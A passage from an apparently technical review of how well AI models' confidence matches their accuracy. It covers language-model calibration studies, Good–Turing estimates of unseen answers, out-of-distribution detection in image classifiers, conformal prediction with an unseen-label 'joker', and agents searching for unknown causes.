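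Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, the correlation between their confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the other six. Their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of the other six, averaged 79.8% confidence in predictions with a 53.0% chance of being right.

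Michael and colleagues think noise is only part of the explanation. A model may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing, which they call "unknown unknowns". LifeEval can't measure this because its questions are about a quantity whose distribution is well known.

### Medical questions without the options

Removing the options from an exam question shows how often a model can recognise an answer it would not have produced. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models the same 2,576 medical questions with and without options. The models included recent systems such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another model judged whether each free answer matched the official one, and a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts.

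Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 24 and 40 points. The largest drops were in two versions of MedGemma, which Google trained specifically for medicine.

Part of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses, since a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the models had guessed at random whenever they didn't know, an accuracy of 82.3% would mean that they knew about 76% of the answers, so removing the options would have lowered their accuracy by only 6 points. In most of the remaining cases, they could presumably recognize the right answer but not come up with it. In Perfors's terms, the answer was in the latent hypothesis space, which holds everything a reasoner can represent, but not among the hypotheses the model was considering. Some questions may also have become unfair because they have several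 defensible answers without the options.

Familiarity with a question seemed to help models more when they had to answer without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen some of them in training. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, by an average of 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. Those questions may simply be easier, but the pattern suggests that models may do worse on problems that nobody has written about before.

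These figures show how far a model's confidence would have to fall to stay calibrated without the options, but they don't show whether it does fall. A model that stated 82% confidence in both versions would be well calibrated on average with the options and overconfident by 31 points without them.

Doctors often begin a case with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on this step, presenting 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, in stages. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched the replies to the manual's "select all that apply" options, so the test is somewhere between choosing from a list and writing one.

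HealthDay (2026) reports that every model failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions but less than 40% of those about the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, reports in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the models' accuracy on the final diagnosis was above 90%.

The 80% failure rate is easy to misread, because a reply counted as a failure unless it included every correct condition and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10), and so fail 80% of such questions. Rao and colleagues also report raw accuracy, the average proportion correct, which was between 81% and 90% across all question types. On that measure, differential diagnosis was about 21 points below final diagnosis, which is a substantial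 gap but much smaller than one would infer from the failure rates.

A model fails if it adds a wrong condition to an otherwise perfect list, or if it includes the patient's actual disease but omits a less likely one, so the failure rate doesn't show how often models missed the actual disease. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, which is plausible, but lists that were too long would also produce failures. The researchers also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings. The models received the next stage of the case regardless of how they did on the differential, so their success with the final diagnosis doesn't prove that they could have recovered from an incomplete list on their own.

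### Overrating the completeness of a list

Medical lists are hard to score because experts can disagree about what belongs on them. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces *MuSoBench*, a set of puzzles with several solutions each, all of which a computer has found in advance. In one kind of puzzle, the model must find every timetable that avoids clashes between courses, rooms and teachers. In the other, it must find every group of numbers in a set that adds up to a target.

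One puzzle, for instance, gives the numbers 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48 and a target of 62. Five combinations add up to the target, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38. A model that lists two of the five has a recall (the share of solutions found) of 40%. After answering, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and Guan and colleagues compare that rating with its recall.

They tested three pairs of models or settings from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. One of each pair reasoned briefly and the other at length. On the timetables, all three that reasoned briefly had calibration errors above 78 points, mostly because they found few solutions and stated high confidence. The errors were at least 18 points lower with long reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error below 10 points, but the Qwen and DeepSeek models still had errors above 56. The Qwen comparison is the best controlled,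 because it used one model with its "thinking" mode on or off. The others compared different models, so differences in training could explain part of the improvement.

Among the models that reasoned at length, confidence was lower when the chains of reasoning were longer, and it fell as the puzzles became more complex. The models that reasoned briefly stayed confident while their recall dropped. When asked to recheck their answers, they found new solutions amounting to less than 0.3% of the total, compared with 0.5% to 3% for the models that reasoned at length. A more pointed prompt, "Wait, there may be other solutions", led the models that reasoned briefly to find more and slightly reduced their overconfidence. It resembles the prompt to consider the unknowns that Walters and colleagues gave people, except that it also directs the model to look for other solutions.

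Guan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, 32 times on each puzzle. They pooled the different solutions and weighted the confidence in each by how often it appeared. Precision in the table is the share of listed solutions that were correct.

| Puzzle | Method | Precision | Recall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetables | One run | 54.9% | 10.0% | 77.2 points |
| Timetables | 32 runs pooled | 74.0% | 49.6% | 64.3 points |
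| Sums | One run | 86.0% | 21.2% | 68.3 points |
| Sums | 32 runs pooled | 72.8% | 51.4% | 65.4 points |

Pooling attempts greatly increased the number of solutions found but reduced the calibration error much less. Even 32 pooled attempts missed about half the solutions, although the model had everything it needed to find them.

However, the confidence question was ambiguous. The instructions told the models to find every solution, but the later prompt asked only for confidence "in the proposed answer". A high number could reasonably refer to whether each listed timetable worked, rather than whether the list was complete. Recall is also a lenient measure of completeness. A model that finds nine of ten solutions to every puzzle has a recall of 90%, but none of its lists is complete, so the calibrated probability that nothing is missing would be zero.

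### Answers of its own, and guesses

A model that produces its own candidates must also judge them, and this seems to introduce a bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes an experiment in which researchers placed an answer in a conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested all four options of each question, so most of the answers were wrong, and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them.

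*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open-weight models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer did not. On a multiple-choice exam, the average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. On a version of the exam without options, the difference was 8 to 20 points. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, showed a difference of 8 to 22 points on the multiple-choice version.

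The model rated answers lower when they were presented as the user's than when they were its own, which is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce. The researchers suggest that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence for it. They recommend presenting a model's answer back to it as if the user had proposed it, which improved calibration without retraining.

Models also differ in how often they decline questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answered wrongly or declined. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, answers 236 wrongly and declines 164, its rate is 236 out of 400, or 59%.

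That was the rate Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models released close together therefore differ widely in how often they guess. Guessing is evidently not inevitable in language models, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that it depends on how developers score them.

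A low rate doesn't prove that a model can tell which answers it lacks, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also measures the model's decisions, not its confidence.

### Confidence from repeated answers

Researchers can measure a model's confidence without asking it to rate itself. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A researcher asks the question many times, groups the replies by meaning, and treats the share in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. Grouping by meaning is needed because "a lung infection" and "pneumonia" may be the same answer in different words.

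Suppose someone describes a patient's symptoms to a model ten times. It answers pneumonia five times, bronchitis twice, and heart failure, asthma and a blood clot in the lung once each. Its confidence in pneumonia is then 50%. Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people judge probabilities similarly, by how often a hypothesis comes to mind.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the largest group's share is slightly too high on average. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one answer will usually come up more often by luck in ten replies, and the larger share will average 62% instead of 50%. The researcher can remove this error by choosing the most common answer in one half of the replies and measuring its share in the other half.

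Wang and colleagues collected 50 replies per question from five commercial models on three sets of open questions. Using separate halves lowered the calibration error in all 15 combinations of model and question set, though never by more than 2 points. In 12 of the 15, it also gave a lower error than the confidence the models stated in words. These are the results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions:

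| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Agreement among repeated answers is the better measure of confidence for every model here, but its errors are still very large. The models often repeated the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues stress that the method measures agreement, not correctness, so a model can score 100% confidence and be wrong every time.

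Claude Opus 4.6 shows the problem on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its most common answer to a question made up 83.5% of its replies on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. The confidence it stated in words was closer to its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 when confidence was measured by how often it repeated an answer. So a model sometimes expresses doubt about an answer it gives almost every time.

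Data of this kind could help separate the hard-easy effect from the effect of missing answers. Wang and colleagues graded every reply, so a researcher could find the questions on which none of the 50 replies was right. The researcher could then compare the model's confidence on these with its confidence on questions where the right answer appeared but was not the most common.

### The Good–Turing estimate

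Ten replies may not include every answer a model would give. The missing mass is the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared, which is the chance that the next reply will give a new one. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next insect they catch is to belong to a species not yet in their sample.

The usual solution is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears the name of Alan Turing. If f₁ answers have appeared exactly once in n replies,

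estimated missing mass = f₁/n.

Among the ten replies about the patient, three diagnoses appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. We can see why by removing each reply in turn and checking whether its diagnosis appears among the other nine. For three of the ten replies it does not, so a new reply seems to have about a 30% chance of giving a new diagnosis.

The estimate is rough when there are few replies. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, cite a result that the estimate's mean squared error can reach about 0.6/*n* in the worst case, where *n* is the number of replies. For ten replies, that is a root-mean-square error of about 25 percentage points.

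A researcher can use the missing mass to adjust the model's confidence. If 30% of the probability belongs to answers that haven't appeared, those that have should share the other 70%, so pneumonia drops from 50% to 35%. This works like reserving probability for a catch-all, except that the size of the reserve comes from data and varies by question.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use the same idea to correct semantic entropy, a popular measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It is

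H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of replies with each meaning. If every reply means the same thing, H is zero, and it rises as the replies spread over more meanings. For the ten diagnoses it is 1.36. That is probably too low, because it treats the answers that have not appeared as impossible. A standard correction first multiplies each share by 0.7. It then gives extra weight to rare answers, to make up for similar ones that the sample missed, and the result is 1.81.

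### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose the model answers pneumonia all ten times, but the patient has a blood clot in the lung. No answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. Semantic entropy is also zero, and the model's confidence in pneumonia is 100%.

This can happen for two reasons. First, the sample may be too small. If the model has a 10% chance of saying something other than pneumonia, all ten replies will be pneumonia about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). More replies or a better formula would help. Second, the model might never mention a blood clot, however often someone asked. The missing mass would then be zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would not show that the model had left out a diagnosis.

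When a model is questioned repeatedly, the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that it will add something new to the list of answers. This differs from the chance that the truth is missing from the list, which is the figure some philosophers doubt anyone can put on the catch-all. An ecologist who sets traps on an island is sampling the island, so the missing mass gives information about the animals that live there. Repeated questions about a patient produce a sample of what the model says, which gives information about the patient only to the extent that the model's answers reflect the patient's condition.

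The estimated missing mass can also be high when the model's answers are correct. If someone asks a model ten times to name a chemical element and gets ten different elements, the estimate is 1, though every reply is right. McCabe and colleagues included questions like this in their tests, some with hundreds of acceptable answers.

### What newer estimators gain

Besides the problem of wrong answers, the Good–Turing estimate is unreliable at its extremes. If all ten replies differ, it gives the observed answers a total probability of zero, so any formula that divides by that total fails. If no answer appears exactly once, it makes no correction for unseen answers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several methods that work better with small samples.

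McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing estimate with a second estimate based on another language model's judgement of how closely the replies agree in meaning. They tested five models on four sets of questions, using the entropy from 100 replies as the best available stand-in for the true value. With ten replies, their method's mean squared error was 31% to 64% lower than that of ordinary semantic entropy.

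McCabe and Huang's *SENECA* starts from a guess at the missing mass, m. It shrinks the shares of the answers seen so far to make room for m, divides m evenly among an estimated number of unseen answers, and calculates how much mass a sample of the same size would be expected to miss. It then adjusts m until the calculated value equals the guess. In simulations with 72 different distributions and ten observations each, this gave lower errors overall than established methods, especially when there were more possible answers than observations. In a test of how well such measures detect wrong answers from language models, a variant came third among several competitors.

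*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third method, SHADE, for cases where only a few replies can be sampled. It also combines a version of the Good–Turing estimate with a measure of how the replies cluster. The table gives the average error in estimating how many different meanings appear in 100 replies, and a detection score, which is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

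| Replies | Error, simple count | Error, SHADE | Detection, ordinary entropy | Detection, SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

SHADE estimates the number of meanings better at every sample size, but with ten replies it is slightly worse than ordinary entropy at detecting wrong answers. A more accurate estimate of how many meanings a model could produce therefore does not always make its wrong answers easier to detect.

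None of these methods helps when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Their formulas then all give one meaning, no missing mass and no uncertainty, as the Good–Turing estimate does. In *SENECA*'calculation, for instance, the only self-consistent estimate is zero. The tests could not have revealed this weakness in the entropy estimates, because the reference values came from the same model's replies.

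### Systems that learn from their own answers

When an AI system learns from its own output, it is especially important to distinguish what the generator has not yet produced from what remains to be discovered. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that repeatedly generate candidate ideas, check them, keep those that pass, and retrain on them. Progress depends on how much probability the current generator gives to valid ideas the system has never found. The Good–Turing estimate instead measures the probability of everything missing from the latest batch, including nonsense and ideas the system found earlier.

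Suppose 70% of a generator's output repeats a few known results and the other 30% is nonsense that is different every time. The estimated missing mass will be about 0.3, but the chance of a new discovery is zero.

Retraining can also lower the estimate of missing mass by narrowing the generator's range, even if the generator hasn't found everything. In the simplest model that Avestimehr and colleagues study, each round of training multiplies the odds of an accepted idea, relative to one not yet found, by a fixed factor. If the two ideas start out equally likely and the factor is 1.65, the accepted one is about 150 times as likely after ten rounds. The generator may then produce almost nothing new, which would make its missing mass look small. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that continually pulling the generator back towards a fixed, broader starting point prevents this narrowing. But that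 can't introduce ideas to which neither the generator nor its starting point gives any probability. Those ideas must come from an outside source, such as a person who suggests them or a procedure that alters and combines existing ideas.

Even when a model can produce every valid idea, finding new ones takes more and more attempts. If the probabilities of the rarer ideas fall off as a power law with exponent α, the number of attempts needed to find D different ideas grows in proportion to D to the power α. With an exponent of 2, finding twice as many ideas takes about four times as many attempts.

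Another way to lengthen a list is to combine the answers of several models. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 88.3% right and 11.7% wrong. A list of every answer that at least one model chose would omit the right answer on only 3.5% of the questions, the ones that all twelve models got wrong. But a majority vote of the twelve models was right 88.0% of the time, no better than the best model alone. The vote picked the right answer in only about 91% of the cases where it was on the list.

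## Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Unlike a language model answering an open question, an image classifier can't give an answer that nobody listed, because its developers choose the classes before training. Researchers have therefore tested how confident classifiers are about pictures unlike their training data, and whether a separate check can detect when the right class is missing.

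### How scores become probabilities

A classifier first gives each class a score, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all the classes).

Suppose a program that classifies animals as cats, dogs or toads gives those classes scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the sum covers only these three classes, the program assigns no probability to the animal being a fox.

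The softmax function also discards information that could have revealed the fox. Its output depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A picture that matches cats well and a picture that matches nothing can therefore get identical probabilities. Larger differences produce near-certainty. Multiplying the original scores by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, raises the probability of "cat" above 0.999.

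Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network becomes nearly certain of one class when almost any input is scaled up far enough. The network's units, called ReLUs, replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score changes at a constant rate. If every pixel value in a picture is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the picture eventually stays in one region. The gaps between the scores then keep growing, and confidence in one class approaches 100%. The result requires that no two classes have scores that change at exactly the same rates.

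Real pictures can't go that far, because pixel values have an upper limit. The theorem also doesn't cover the transformers behind today's language models, whose scores don't change at constant rates. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on ordinary pictures too. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and tested it on other images. The last column gives results for a second network, which they also trained to spread its probability evenly on random noise.

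| Pictures shown | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| The ten known classes | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Other animals and objects | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network was right about 91% of the time on the known classes and overconfident by about 4 points. On the other pictures, every answer was wrong, so it was overconfident by 76 to 83 points. Its confidence fell by less than 20 points when the right class was missing. Training with noise corrected the overconfidence on noise and most of it on house numbers, but made no difference on other animals and objects, which look most like the known classes.

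Some networks have low confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to stored examples, give every class about the same probability far from those examples. With ten classes, each gets about 10%. Such a network still can't answer "something else", but its low confidence would warn a user.

### A blurred cat and a fox

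Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A blurred photograph of a cat is a shifted input from a known class. The blur lowers q, the accuracy when the truth is on the list, but does not raise the omission rate, m. A photograph of a fox, if foxes are an unknown class, raises m because the truth is missing from the list.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of shift. They distorted images of known classes in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a median calibration error of 0.127 across the 80 combinations of distortion type and intensity, and an error of at least 0.288 on the worst quarter.

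Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant that developers choose using held-out data. For example, dividing scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. Temperature scaling reduced the median error to 0.049, but the worst quarter still had errors of at least 0.180. The constant suits the network's accuracy on clean pictures and doesn't change when accuracy drops. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better, with a median error of 0.037 and errors of at least 0.110 in the worst quarter.

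Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture that included DNA from sixty classes absent from training. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on the known classes. On the mixture, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

Open-set recognition, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues set out in 2013, is the task of labelling inputs from known classes and rejecting inputs from unknown ones. According to *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), almost all vision models at the time relied on the assumption that every input would belong to a known class. Geng, Huang and Chen explain in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) that this assumption is unrealistic because developers can seldom collect examples of every class a system might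 be given.

*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, argues that neither rejecting inputs about which the classifier is uncertain nor adding a class for everything else is enough to handle unknown inputs, because the classifier can be confident about an input that is unknown.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a classifier can be confident about an unknown input and uncertain about a known one. A classifier that separates cars from trucks learns only the features that distinguish them, and a dog may happen to have the features of a truck. The classifier can also be rightly uncertain about a photograph that shows two known objects at once. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with a standard measure, which sets the rejection threshold so that 95% of pictures of known objects pass and then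 counts how many pictures of unknown objects also pass. Methods based on the classifier's scores let through over 60% of the unknown ones on average.

In one test of an extra class, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. What the network learns from a catch-all class depends on the examples its developers thought to include.

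### Detecting unknown classes in newer models

Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures and can score how well a picture matches any phrase. Users can therefore choose their own list of classes, including ones not used in training, but that list can still omit the correct class. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* reports that even the best of these models often assign an object to a listed class with high confidence when its real class is not on the list.

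A model may also fail to recognise something even when the user supplies its name. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on pictures of 560 concepts, including recent things and fictional ones. A model counted as recognising a concept if it scored the match between the picture and the name above a threshold based on unrelated pictures. No model recognised more than 79.8% of the full set or 59.6% of a harder subset. On the harder subset, the average rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for those released in 2025, with a dip in 2023. Some failures may be due to mislabelled pictures, because Luo and colleagues built the harder subset from pictures that an older model matched poorly to their labels. This would tend to select any mislabelled pictures from their web searches.

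Detectors for unknown classes also work much better on some subjects than on others. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared seven detectors on 17 collections of pictures. When set to accept 95% of known pictures, every detector also accepted at least 89% of unknown ones on its worst collection. The researchers trace this partly to the softmax function. Some detectors use softmax probabilities, which show how far the best match stands out from the others, while other detectors use the raw scores, which also show how good the best match is. On a collection of bird species, a softmax detector accepted 23% of unknown pictures and a raw-score detector only 2%, but the softmax detector did better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects.

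De la Jara and colleagues therefore accept a picture only if it passes the original detector and separate checks on both kinds of evidence. This lowered the softmax detector's average from 42.6% to 30.5%.

Unknown classes can also be harder to detect when they resemble the known ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector whose known classes were those of ImageNet let through 18% of pictures from a collection of textures, but 61% from NINCO, a collection of objects closer to the known classes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures belong to unknown classes, and the detector passes 95% of the others. If it passes 18% of the unknown ones, they make up 4.5% of what passes. If it passes 61%, they make up 14%, and a classifier that labeled every picture that passed could be right about at most 86% of them.

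These pass rates measure how much the scores of known and unknown pictures overlap, not how confident the model was. If the threshold is low, a picture can pass even when the model's confidence on it has fallen considerably.

The most encouraging results come from detectors that use a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts an input into, instead of its class probabilities. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) measured how far each input's representation lay from the average representation of known inputs, allowing for how much known inputs' representations normally vary. The table shows the probability that an unknown picture scores as more unusual than a known one, for three sizes of the vision model DINOv3. A probability of 0.5 is no better than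 chance.

| Model size | SSB-hard pictures | NINCO pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Both collections contain unknown objects similar to the known ones. On easier collections, the scores were nearly perfect. The pattern was similar for text. In spotting requests of a kind the system didn't handle, the smallest of three Qwen3 language models scored 0.856 and the largest scored 0.903. Li and colleagues also found that larger models did better, though they thought progress on similar-looking unknowns was extremely slow. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Barkley and colleagues used newer models and different pictures.

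A detector of this kind looks for unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones for which the right hypothesis is missing. A photograph of a fox looks different from photographs of cats, dogs and toads. But a patient with a disease that nobody has described may have an ordinary cough and fever, and the notes would look like thousands of others.

### Does calibration carry over to new tasks?

Language models rarely have a fixed list of classes, so researchers studying them ask whether calibration learned on one set of tasks holds on another. They often train a calibrator, a program that turns signals from a model into a probability that its answer is right.

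One reason a calibrator might fail on a new task is that the model overlooks the true answer more often than it did in training. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has considered the true answer, and it overlooks the true answer in 5% of training questions. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the calibrator learns to report that figure. If the model overlooks the true answer in 30% of questions on a new task, its accuracy drops to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Unless the signals the calibrator uses change too, it will be overconfident by 22.5 percentage points.

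Calibration often remains good when new questions resemble those used in training. *BaseCal* (2026) trained a calibrator on one of four sets of factual questions and tested it on the others. The calibrator's average calibration error on a new set differed from that on the original by only 0.0005. A competing method, which rescaled confidence to fit the training answers, failed when accuracy differed between sets. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts how confident a model's wording sounds. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, an adjustment learned on a different set reduced one measure of error about as much as one learned on SQuAD 2.0.

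*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) offers a hypothesis for why this might work. The relation between confidence and accuracy looked similar in models of different sizes, so it may reflect something general about language models rather than the subject of the questions.

Results are less consistent when the subject changes. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes, small programs that estimate confidence from a model's internal state. They carried over fairly well to new questions in the same field, but not reliably from factual knowledge to mathematics. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) compared four methods that learned confidence from mathematics problems and then faced factual questions:

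| Method | Calibration error on factual questions |
|---|---|
| CoCal, a separate companion model | 0.104 |
| PostCal | 0.176 |
| RLCR | 0.354 |
| DCPO | 0.483 |

RLCR and DCPO, which train the answering model itself to state its confidence, did much worse than the separate companion model on the same change of subject, so the training method matters a great deal. *CALIBER* (2026) also trained on mathematics and improved calibration on graduate-level science questions and trivia. It treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a separate and more extreme shift, and concludes that calibration on unfamiliar tasks remains difficult. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an extra stage of training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976 on mathematical tasks, but only from 0.548 to 0.643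 on general reasoning.

Training on a wider range of tasks may help. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trained a calibrator on many classification tasks and compared each new task with them by plotting the model's average confidence and accuracy. A mix of three language models and ten data sets covered the new tasks well enough for the calibrator to work on them. But measuring accuracy on a new task requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could make this comparison for an unsolved problem.

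### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence level, and aims for the set to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a hospital has a diagnostic classifier and 99 past cases that it didn't use to train the classifier.

1. For each past case, the hospital takes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. A high number means the classifier did badly.
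2. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff.
3. For a new patient, it calculates the same number for every diagnosis and keeps those at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, it keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The number for the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over patients, and the rate may be much lower for those with a rare disease.

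Distribution shift violates the assumption. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces blurrier images, the classifier will tend to give true diagnoses lower probabilities than it did in the 99 past cases. More of them will miss the cutoff, so the sets will contain the true diagnosis less than 90% of the time.

Even without any shift, prediction sets can contain the truth less often than intended if a label is missing from the data. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual methods assume every possible label has already appeared. Exchangeability doesn't ensure this, because a random sample can miss a rare disease. If the next patient has that disease, the prediction set can't include it, however many diagnoses the set contains. Xie and colleagues prove that if the next label is new with probability m, the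 set contains the true label with probability at most 1 − m. That is also the highest confidence at which a reasoner with omission rate m can be calibrated. With a 90% target and an m of 5%, the actual rate is between 85% and about 90%. In one of their examples, m is 50%, which limits the rate to at most 50%.

One solution is to add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. The prediction set includes the joker unless there is enough evidence that the label is not new. Part of that evidence is a version of the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next label is new, (f₁ + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples and f₁ is the number of labels that appear exactly once. If a collection of 999 photographs contains 49 people who appear only once, the estimate is 50/1,000, or 5%. The photographs are a sample of the world, unlike a model's repeated answers, so the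 estimate applies to the people the system will encounter.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80%. When the system had few photographs to learn from, many people in the test were new to it, and standard conformal prediction fell short of the target, while the method with the joker stayed close to it. The version that did best has a proven guarantee only as the amount of data grows without limit, but a more cautious version has one for any amount of data.

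A guarantee of average coverage still allows a method to fail on every case with a new label. If these make up less than 10% of cases, prediction sets that never include the joker, which stands for any new label, can miss all of them and still meet a 90% target. This happened in Xie and colleagues' simulations when new labels were very rare.

The joker also depends on exchangeability. If a disease that was absent from a hospital's records begins to spread, an estimate based on the old records will stay low while the true omission rate rises. Xie and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.

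## Experiments on AI agents investigating an unknown cause

An AI agent looking for the cause of a fault can choose what to observe next, whereas a classifier has to judge whatever picture it receives. The agent can therefore discover that its list of hypotheses is incomplete, but only if it runs an experiment whose result nothing on the list explains and then draws the right conclusion from that result. Studies published in 2026 found failures at both steps.

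### Candidates that agree because they share a mistake

Investigators often choose experiments for which their remaining hypotheses predict different results, and grow more confident as the predictions converge. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that this misleads investigators when every hypothesis omits the same mechanism. The predictions are then similar because the hypotheses share a mistake, but investigators can take the similarity for progress towards the truth.

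The proof is an example with only two experiments. The investigator believes that experiment A gives readings scattered around an unknown number θ, and that experiment B gives readings scattered around zero. The belief about A is right, but B's readings scatter around some other number.

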